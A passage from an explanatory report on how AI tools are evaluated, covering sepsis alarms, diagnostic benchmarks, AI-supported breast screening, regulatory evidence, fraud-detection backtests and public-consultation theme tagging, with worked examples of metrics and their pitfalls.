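| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
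| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time its results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

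The last row also calls for caution because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. They did this because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. But a hospital has to include these patients if it wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients the alarm will catch. At Michigan, the alarm caught 60% of the 70% who remained, which is only 42% of all sepsis patients.

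The reference answer has improved, but it still depends on doctors' decisions. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if somebody had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing, so the results leave out sepsis that nobody treated. The alarm was also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

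#### One score per patient or one per alert

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much the result of evaluating a sepsis model depends on which of its scores are included. They used 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version of the model was running silently and without local adjustment.

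Researchers tested a sepsis prediction model on past hospital stays in two ways. They first gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then checked the model's predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

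The first method makes the model look more accurate than it is in two ways. It doesn't count false alarms that sepsis patients set off days before they fell ill. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they have less time to set off an alarm.

Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off, to spare the staff repeated alerts. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced later, correct ones.

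The 0.62 may understate how well the model performs at a hospital that adjusts it. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally adjusted version reached 0.84 with the same eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. But nurses and doctors receive individual alerts, so a hospital should ask for the figures per alert as well as per patient.

### Diagnostic puzzles

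Researchers have tested diagnostic software on published puzzle cases since the 1950s. They most often use the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which prints difficult cases from a teaching hospital along with the final diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, turned 304 of these cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case answers. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

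Microsoft also built a system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. The comparison group was 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
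| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' figures come from the 56 newest cases, and the other figures come from all 304. Microsoft kept those 56 cases aside until its system was finished, partly to check whether the models had memorised older ones. The AI systems did at least as well on the new cases as on the older ones. Most of the new cases appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so memorisation is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, though the check can't rule out a smaller effect.

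The doctors could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In practice, a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist. The result therefore shows that the system is much better at these puzzles than a generalist working alone from memory. This is impressive, but hospitals do not have to choose between the system and a doctor working under those conditions.

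The scoring looks sound, even though the judge, o3, also powered the best system and could have favoured that system's diagnoses. When Microsoft's doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with o3's grades on only five, and four of those grades had been too strict.

#### How puzzles differ from ordinary patients

The journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. No patient in the test is healthy or has a harmless complaint that will clear up without treatment. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure false positives. Most people who see a family doctor about a headache do not have a rare disease, and a system that keeps looking for one could do harm. The cost column shows that o3 on its own ordered far more testing than the doctors did, which is some reason to worry about this.

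Published cases are tidier than real medical records because a doctor has already decided which facts matter. A real record may contain copied notes, missing results and a patient's vague account of when symptoms began.

### Emergency department records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on both diagnostic puzzles and real patient records. On the 143 puzzles, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% and put it first in 52%.

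The model scored 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging from the percentages, however, only 34 cases came from after the cutoff. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points higher on the newer cases to 23 points higher on the older ones, so the comparison could easily have missed a substantial benefit from remembering cases in the training data.

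Six other cases had been kept unpublished to prevent memorisation. On these, o1-preview scored a median of 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual reference sources. The gap was about as large as the other results suggested, but with six cases it fell just short of statistical significance.

The emergency department test is stronger evidence about ordinary work. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail:

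1. The researchers randomly selected patients who came to a Boston emergency department during a two-week period and whom the hospital then admitted.
2. They copied the text of each record as it stood at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.
3. Two senior doctors each read the complete record, including later visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. They settled any disagreements together.
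4. The o1 model and two other senior doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at every point, using only the text available by then.
5. Software put all the lists into the same format, and the doctors from step 3 graded them without knowing who or what had written them. They nearly always said that they couldn't tell.

The final version covers 76 patients. These are the shares of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close:

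| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

With the files from patients' arrival, o1 diagnosed nine more patients correctly than the better of the two doctors. With the files from admission, the difference was only two patients. Those later files included the treating doctors' assessments, so the admission results partly measure how well o1 and the two doctors used somebody else's diagnosis.

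The sample is small, so the 95% Wilson interval for o1's 67.1% is wide, from 56% to 77%. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing them, though many of their differences may have been a point or two on a scale of 0 to 5. The test excluded patients whom the department sent home, so, like the puzzles, it can't show how often the model would suspect serious illness in somebody who was fine.

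Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* praised the design but objected to some of the publicity. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey criticised a press release for saying the model outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because the task was to write a list of diagnoses. Emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs help first, what to do immediately and whom to admit. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which kinds of patients the model got wrong, for example whether they were older or didn't speak English.

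The earlier version claimed "superhuman" performance in its title, but the *Science* version dropped the word. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept and want trials with real patients. Newer models would probably score higher on the same records, but the experts' objections would still apply.

### Breast screening

Breast screening is a good area for comparing archive tests with live use, because screening programmes keep old scans and can find out which women later developed cancer. Researchers can run software on those scans and count the cancers it marks, including ones that radiologists missed. But they can't tell this way whether a radiologist would have believed the mark and called the woman back.

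The Swedish MASAI trial measured the whole mammography screening process. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University, the trial used AI risk scores to assign each scan one reader or two, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

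| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. ecancer, a news site, reported that AI "reduces the rate" of later diagnoses by 12%, but the reduction may be due to chance. The trial showed only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure.

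The improvement in sensitivity is better supported. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. We can calculate from the table that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of about 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have been safe to leave until the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. But the gain was in invasive cancers, not in the earliest kind, which hasn't spread into surrounding tissue, and that makes a real benefit more likely.

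An archive test could not have measured the change in interval cancers. The women in an archive were screened without AI, so their interval cancers are the ones that ordinary screening missed. Researchers can check whether the software marks those women's scans and estimate how many cancers it might have caught. But they have to screen women with radiologists using the software, and with many scans getting only one reader, then wait two years to find out how many women still develop cancer between rounds.

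Archive results only partly predicted the live ones, because the two kinds of study measure different things. A good archive score is a reason to expect that software could help radiologists find more cancers, and in MASAI, radiologists using the software did find more. Archive studies also gave some reason for caution. *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) cites reviews in which AI models often did worse on scans from other hospitals, with the largest drop in specificity. Specificity did not fall in MASAI, but radiologists made the final decisions, so the trial doesn't show how the software would have done alone.

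### What regulators accept

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, of which 96.2% used this route. The route typically requires limited new clinical evidence and no prospective trial, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*, so a good result on archived scans can be enough for authorisation.

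Several teams have counted how much evidence there is, and their figures are easy to confuse:

- **No clinical validation data.** MedTech Dive reports on a *Nature Medicine* article in which researchers at the University of North Carolina found no such data for 226 of 521 devices authorised from 1995 to 2022, or 43%.
- **No prospective test.** *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. Only 33 (5%) had a prospective test, and only 56 (8%) had a test that included a human user.
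- **No registered trial.** The study of 1,357 devices that linked only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial looked for links in the FDA's public summaries, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. It would have missed a trial that the summary didn't link to.

All three counts depend on what companies and the FDA publish, so some devices may have had better tests than the public can see. Even so, the FDA regularly authorises AI devices without a publicly reported prospective test. Authorisation therefore does not prove that a device helps patients, or that it will work on a particular hospital's scanners.

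The FDA has begun to put more weight on what happens after a device is authorised. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI devices that covers the whole life of a product, including how manufacturers should monitor its performance once it is in use. FDA guidance is not binding, however. Flanders and colleagues write that not all suppliers monitor how their models perform at each hospital, and that those who do always do it incompletely. Much of the monitoring therefore falls to the hospital.

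Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, divide evaluation into three jobs. The first is to track the tool itself, including its accuracy, its false alarms and changes in the incoming data. The second is to check whether patients still seem to benefit. The third is to run trials that can show whether the tool caused the benefit, since patients may do better for other reasons, such as a new treatment. They recommend agreeing in advance which warning signs from the first two jobs should trigger a trial.

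## Financial audit and fraud detection

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are free of serious errors, and AI tools now help with tasks such as finding unusual payments. Testing such a tool on old accounts is harder than testing one on old medical scans. A cancer that doctors miss is usually found within a few years, but a fraud may never be discovered because the people committing it try to hide it.

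### Four possible reference answers

| Reference answer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-year audit file | What last year's auditors tested and concluded | Errors they overlooked, and everything they didn't test |
| Restated accounts | Figures that the company later corrected | Errors and frauds that nobody found |
| Enforcement action | Frauds that a regulator pursued | Undiscovered frauds, and ones the regulator let go |
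| Random tax audit | What an examiner found in a return picked by chance | Income that left no trace |

Audit files are plentiful, and a language model is unlikely to have read them in training because they are confidential. But auditors often test only a sample of transactions, so many invoices have no known answer. Counting those as correct would repeat the mistake of counting every patient without a biopsy as healthy. Using restatements to identify fraud has the same flaw, and it also produces false positives, because some restatements correct honest mistakes, such as a misread accounting rule.

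Researchers in the United States mostly use enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. These releases are an incomplete record, even of famous cases. *Prediction*, a chapter of an online textbook on accounting research, reports that a widely used set of them contains only one connected with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. That release is an order against Citigroup, a bank that had helped Enron make its cash flow look better. Without it, researchers using the set would have counted Enron's accounts as honest.

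Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies fake their accounts in one year, and the regulator catches 30 of them. A tool flags 100 companies: 10 of the caught frauds, 20 frauds that nobody found and 70 honest companies. The backtest measures precision as 10%, but the true figure is 30%. Measured recall is 10 of 30, or 33%, which happens to be close to the true 30%.

Now suppose the tool has learned to spot only the kind of fraud the regulator already looks for. It flags the same 10 caught frauds, but only two of the hidden ones. True recall drops to 12%, but measured precision and recall stay the same, so nobody could use enforcement records to tell the two tools apart.

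### Why random audits make a better reference

Tax offices choose most audits on suspicion, but the American and British authorities also audit some returns at random, mainly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. These random audits partly solve the problem of missing answers, because any kind of return can be selected, including kinds that no inspector would have thought to check.

In an invented example, a tax office receives 100,000 returns, of which 10,000 understate the tax due. Cash businesses filed 4,000 of the wrong returns and landlords filed 6,000. An AI tool flags 90% of the wrong returns from cash businesses but only 20% of those from landlords.

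Suppose a tool flags 90% of incorrect tax returns from cash businesses but only 20% of those from landlords. If inspectors have only ever audited cash businesses, a backtest on their files gives a recall of 90%. If they instead audited a random sample of 2,000 returns, they would find about 200 incorrect ones, 80 from cash businesses and 120 from landlords. The tool would flag about 72 and 24 of these, so measured recall would match the true figure of 48%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 55%.

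Random selection means that inspectors spend most of their time on people who did nothing wrong, in this case 1,800 of the 2,000. Sampling suspicious returns more heavily and then weighting the results reduces this wasted time. Random selection also doesn't reveal what the inspectors miss. If a builder takes cash and writes nothing down, the return may pass a full audit and be counted as honest in the test.

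### Predicting fraud from company accounts

*Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known recent backtest in this field. The aim was to predict which companies would turn out to have faked their accounts, using only figures from the published accounts and the share price.

The data covered 146,045 firm-years, each being one company's accounts for one year. The SEC's releases marked 964 as fraudulent, or about 0.7%. Ordinary methods work poorly when fraud is this rare. *Prediction* fitted a standard logistic regression to 67,174 firm-years from similar data. The model identified only one of the 209 frauds, yet its accuracy was 99.7%.

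Bao and colleagues used a method called RUSBoost, which works roughly like this:

1. Take the fraudulent firm-years and an equal number of honest ones, picked at random.
2. Build a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the figures, that separates the two groups.
3. Give more weight to the firm-years that the tree got wrong, draw a new sample and build another tree.
4. Repeat this many times (the published model had 3,000 trees) and combine the trees' votes into one score.

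They gave the model 28 raw items, such as total assets and inventories, instead of the financial ratios that accountants usually prefer. For each test year from 2003 to 2008, they trained it on accounts from at least two years earlier and flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores, about 60 a year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), the researchers' own summary, reports two measures, AUROC and NDCG@k. NDCG@k suits a regulator with time for only k investigations. Each fraud in the top k positions on the list adds 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1) points, where i is its position, and the total is divided by the best possible total. For example, suppose a year has two frauds and the regulator can investigate three companies. Frauds in positions 1 and 3 add 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The best possible total, with the frauds in positions 1 and 2, is 1 +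 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.5 ÷ 1.63, or 0.92.

The new model had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.672 for an older logistic regression based on financial ratios. Its NDCG@k was 0.049, about 75% higher than the older model's 0.028. It also correctly flagged 16 fraudulent firm-years, compared with nine for the older model.

### One fraud on both sides of the test

The typical accounting fraud in this data lasted two years, and one in ten lasted four years or more. A fraud that runs from 2000 to 2004 can therefore appear in both the training data for 2001 and the test data for 2003. A flexible model may then learn to recognise the company instead of the fraud.

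Bao and colleagues knew about this risk, and their paper describes a safeguard. If a fraud spanned both the training and test periods, they relabelled its training years as honest. Their code identified these frauds by matching the SEC's case numbers.

In *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) reran the code and found that the safeguard had failed for some cases. The dataset gave 17 of the 413 fraud cases two numbers each, because a year in the middle of each fraud was missing. One was the fraud at Delphi, a car parts maker, which ran from 2000 to 2004. Its early years were numbered 25041 and its later years 25042. The code therefore treated the two parts as separate frauds and left the early years in the training data, marked as fraud.

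Those 17 cases accounted for ten of the model's 16 correct flags. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model made nine correct flags and its precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the older regression's published precision of 2.63%.

#### The reply and the correction

In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao and colleagues said they found no evidence that the problem changed their conclusions. According to Walker's *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), their main arguments were that Walker had ignored their other test periods and should have retuned the number of trees after changing the labels. They also argued that the case number alone may be a poor guide, because news of a fraud's early years can come out before the SEC acts.

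The first argument made little difference, since retuning raised the count from nine to ten. The last argument has some merit in principle, but a missing figure in a database does not show that anyone had discovered the fraud, as Gow (2022) points out in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*

In September 2022 the researchers published a correction, which Klein quotes in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (2023). They wrote that a coding error had left about 10% of the spanning cases unchanged, "which in turn helped model performance". Walker maintains that the fault was in the dataset, not the code. The *Journal of Accounting Research* considered Walker's misconduct complaint and closed the case in 2023 without finding misconduct. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, thinks the inquiry was inadequate.

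| Test years 2003–2008 | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, new model | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| AUROC, older regression | 0.672 | about 0.67 |
| NDCG@k, new model | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| NDCG@k, older regression | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Correct flags, new model | 16 | 10 |
| Correct flags, older regression | 9 | 8 |

The AUROC hardly changed, so the new model may still be somewhat better at ranking companies overall. But it no longer has an advantage among the top-ranked companies, which a regulator would check first. A lead of ten correct flags to eight could easily be chance. The correction also emphasizes 2003 to 2005, when the new model still did better, but the main test period in the original paper was 2003 to 2008. Choosing the period after seeing the results inflates a score in the same way as choosing the best of 20 prompts.

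Looking up each correctly flagged company in the training data would have caught the problem early. If most of them are already there, marked as frauds, the score should be re-examined, because the tool may be recognizing those companies. As with other related cases, it is safer to put all of a company's years in either the training data or the test data, but this is difficult when the data are split by date.

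Even the original figures would have been of limited use to an auditor. Ten of roughly 356 flags were correct, which is about 35 false alarms for each known fraud. Beneish and Vorst (2021), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven fraud models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. They concluded that all seven would cost auditors too much to use. Some false alarms may be frauds that nobody has found, but an auditor still has to pay to investigate them.

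### When each fraud became known

Suppose a company fakes its 2015 accounts, and a newspaper exposes the fraud in 2019. A backtest built today imitates an analyst working in 2016. The database now marks the 2015 accounts as fraudulent, but in 2016 the accounts still passed as honest. A model trained on today's label therefore learns from a discovery that was only made in 2019.

The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the training years and the test year. Bao and colleagues left two years because earlier research had found that a fraud takes about that long to come to light. That wouldn't be enough here, because a model tested on 2017 accounts would train on accounts up to 2015, and an analyst reading the 2017 accounts in 2018 still wouldn't have known about the fraud.

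*Prediction* checked the real dates and found a median of 3.7 years between the end of a fraud's last year and the SEC's release. It then worked out how many of the frauds known today were still unannounced on 30 September 2002:

| Year of the accounts | Frauds not yet announced |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 24% |
| 1997 | 51% |
| 1998 | 70% |
| 1999 | 83% |
| 2000 | 90% |

A longer gap would solve this but leave the model with only old accounts to learn from. A better method is to give each training case the label it had on the date the prediction is supposed to be made. This also makes Bao and colleagues' relabelling unnecessary, because the SEC had not announced any of the spanning frauds by then. When *Prediction* retested RUSBoost this way, the AUROC was 0.705 and NDCG@k was 0.029. The settings also differed from those in the original test, so the label dates may not explain all of the change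 in results.

The labels on test cases should include everything known today, and the test years should be old enough for most frauds to have come out. For example, an investor named Matt Earl suspected fraud at the German payments company Wirecard and bet against its shares in November 2015. The share price then rose from €46.50 to about €228 by August 2018, and no enforcement followed until June 2020. A backtest run in 2018 would have counted a correct warning about Wirecard as a false alarm.

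Waiting longer doesn't always make fraud records more complete. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because regulators pursued less accounting fraud from about 2009, so more of the later frauds may never appear in the records.

With a language model, dating the labels isn't enough, because the model has probably read about Enron and Wirecard.

### What the audit regulators say about testing

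For its *Thematic Review* (2025), Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the six largest audit firms how they approve automated tools, including ones without AI. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before using it, for example by comparing its output with the expected output. Only two recorded the tool's limitations on the approval form. Most retested a tool only after a change, although one required a new test at least every three years.

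None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Those that monitored use mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop formal measures of the tools' effect on quality. The firms gave their answers in 2024 and may have improved since.

A firm could begin by testing an AI tool on closed audits in which it already knows of a serious error. Some teams would redo the work with the tool and others without it, and the firm would compare how many errors each group found. Comparing the number of later restatements would be closer to the real aim, but restatements are rare and take years to appear.

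In March 2026, the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it called the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), tests may include ordinary cases, unusual ones, a diverse range of others, and cases that probe known weaknesses such as overconfidence. The FRC expects many of these tests to be qualitative and suggests structured criteria to keep the judgements consistent. It leaves firms to decide, using their professional judgement, how many errors are acceptable.

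One of its examples is a tool that summarises board minutes. The imaginary firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries. It doesn't require perfect accuracy, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. This is sensible, but the firm could also measure the tool's performance by listing in advance what each summary should include and counting the omissions, as a law office can when it tests a tool on old research questions.

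The guidance also describes releasing a tool to a few teams before full approval, while they still carry out the usual audit work. This resembles a silent trial, except that the teams can see the tool's output. If the teams finish their own work before looking at the output, the firm gets a set of blind answers with little extra work.

The American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has mostly been gathering information. For the PCAOB's *Spotlight* (2024), staff asked firms that together audit most of the US stock market by value how they used generative AI. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* quotes the board as saying this was part of research into whether new guidance or standards were needed.

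Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the agency had fallen behind on AI and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models. The board got new leadership in February 2026. In May it was still collecting views on its priorities, and many of the people who wrote to it put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

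## Public comment review

Governments often ask the public to comment on a policy before they adopt it. Analysts then work out which themes come up, such as "the fee is too high", and mark which themes each response contains. They also have to notice when a single response raises an important point nobody else has made. Noticing such points is a legal duty in the United States, because an agency's final rule must respond to all significant or material comments, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

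The first two jobs are slow, and an AI tool can save a lot of money on them. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, estimates that its tool cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%. The British government has tested such tools mostly on these two jobs.

### Scoring one response

A response can contain several themes, so testers usually calculate an F1 score for each response and then average the scores. For example, if the tool marks themes A and B in a response and a reviewer marks A, B and C, the F1 score for that response is 0.8, treating the reviewer's themes as correct.

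1. Both of the tool's themes are correct, so precision is 2 ÷ 2, or 1.
2. The tool found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.
3. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.8.

If the tool gets the next response exactly right, that response scores 1 and the average is 0.9.

Averaging this way stops a few long responses from dominating the result, but it also gives rare points almost no weight. If theme C was a serious flaw in the policy that only one of 10,000 people spotted, missing it would lower the average score by 0.2 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00002.

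F1 is undefined for a response in which neither the tool nor the reviewer marked a theme. Some testers drop these responses and others score them as 1, so anyone comparing two tools should check that the testers treated them the same way. In the Department for Transport's tests, the choice changed the score by at most one percentage point.

### The transport department's tool

The Department built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini models. It works in four steps:

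1. A language model reads the responses several times in different random orders and proposes themes each time.
2. The tool merges the duplicates into one list.
3. People read a random sample of the responses and edit the list.
4. Several model runs mark the themes in every response, and a theme counts if most of them agree on it.

In the blind test, people had already analysed about 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. CAT found 124 of their 165 themes (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% depending on the question. Only half of CAT's themes matched a human one. The Department did not check whether the rest were real themes that the analysts missed, minor points that they left out on purpose, or inventions.

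CAT scored an F1 of 0.75 at marking themes in responses. It was given the human list of themes, which made the task easier than the whole job, where a tool also has to write the list and can't mark a theme it left out. The Department cites a 2024 study by John Francis and colleagues in which models used their own lists while the reference answers used a human one. None scored above 0.45. Those models are old, and two sensible lists can divide a subject differently, but the lower scores are a good reason to test the steps together as well as separately.

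In live pilots, reviewers saw CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with. CAT's original list contained 90% of the final themes, and its marking scored 0.93.

The difference between 0.75 and 0.93 does not isolate the effect of anchoring, because the two tests used different data. Most of the blind test used answers that paid online participants wrote and crowd workers labelled. In the live marking test, social researchers checked 720 responses from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of Kharkiv residents. The Department had also improved the tool before some of the pilots.

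In the blind test, CAT's average precision was 0.71, so it marked many themes that the annotators had not. In the live test, precision was 0.96, so reviewers struck out very few of its themes. They may have accepted reasonable readings that they would not have thought of themselves, or they may have let mistakes through. To find out which, the Department could randomly split one set of responses between reviewers who see CAT's output and reviewers who don't.

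The Department also shows a confidence interval next to each theme's share of responses. The interval covers only sampling error, which is the smaller problem when the tool reads every response. In the blind test, CAT averaged a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71. A tool with those scores marks a theme about 1.27 times (0.90 ÷ 0.71) as often as it should. A theme that really appears in 10% of 25,000 responses would be reported at 12.7%, with an interval of only 0.4 points either way. Labelling a random sample blind and adjusting the total to match would correct this overcount.

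### Consult in three consultations

Consult is a similar tool from the Incubator for AI, a team inside the British government. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to the responses. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

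The least reassuring result is that Consult used the label "Other" only 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. The label is for responses that gave a reason missing from the list of themes. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", because they had found a reason that Consult missed.

The figure of 793 somewhat overstates the problem, because reviewers also used "Other" for responses that were simply negative, and sometimes when they had overlooked a theme on the list. When they looked back, they found that Consult's first, longer list had covered most of the missing themes and that they had cut it too much. The reviewers were therefore partly responsible for the failure, but once the list was set, Consult hardly ever signalled that a theme was missing.

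The second live test used the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence. According to the Department for Transport's summary, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against human reviewers, higher than the groups of reviewers scored against each other. Reviewers added new themes for about 12% of responses.

The largest test covered a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people took part in two phases. In the first, two reviewers separately checked Consult's marking of the same 17,000 responses, and comparing their final answers gave a score of 0.710. In the second, reviewers checked 70,738 responses, one reviewer to each, and comparing Consult's answers with the reviewer's gave a score of 0.816. Consult had drawn up its themes before the consultation closed, so the team checked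 another 3,400 responses afterwards. Consult scored 0.849 on these, which suggests that late responses had not made the themes out of date.

Reviewers in this test chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, meaning that the response made a real point that fitted no theme. The Incubator reasonably takes the low figure as a sign that the list was missing no common theme. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and Consult did not have the "None of the above" option, so if the department stops checking every response, nobody will know which ones fit no theme.

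### Does the tool agree with people more than they agree with each other?

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's marking agreed with a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers agreed with each other. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds that the tool is as good as a person, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer.

Suppose two reviewers each independently change the tool's answer on a random fifth of the responses. Each reviewer then agrees with the tool on 80% of responses, but both keep the tool's answer on only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). They might make the same change to a few of the others, but they would still agree with the tool more than with each other, whether its answers were good or bad.

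The result would reverse if the reviewers mostly made the same changes, which would happen if Consult kept making obvious mistakes. So the finding is some evidence that Consult made few mistakes that two people would both notice when spending a median of 19 seconds per response. It is not evidence that Consult would match people who had read the responses without its help.

The comparison also takes the two scores from different phases. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases, and the second phase used a different sample. A smaller test in the annex, which compared Consult with the reviewers in both phases, shows how much these changes can matter. For three questions, it used the responses people had sent in through a campaign website.

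| F1 score | Main consultation | Campaign responses |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: two reviewers | 0.710 | about 0.48 |
| Phase 1: Consult and each reviewer | not in the main results | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Phase 2: Consult and one reviewer | 0.816 | about 0.86 |

In the first phase, Consult agreed with the campaign reviewers slightly less than they agreed with each other, though the margins of error overlap. In the second phase, its score nearly doubled. The Incubator takes the two results as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass human agreement. But a jump that large is better evidence that something other than the tool's skill changed between the phases, such as the themes or how reviewers worked.

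The human benchmark also varies. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier test in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. Consult's score of 0.76 in Scotland is below that but above the 0.710 from the benefits consultation.

A fair comparison needs people who label the same responses without seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport has such labels for CAT. On eight questions that crowd workers labelled, CAT's agreement with the workers (kappa) was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their agreement with each other. Two Department researchers agreed with each other more closely on 50 responses (0.77) than CAT agreed with the human labels (0.60), but they had an advantage because they had written the list of themes together. CAT seems about as consistent with crowd workers as they are with each other, but the evidence that it matches trained researchers is weak.

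### Four models and 1,260 comments

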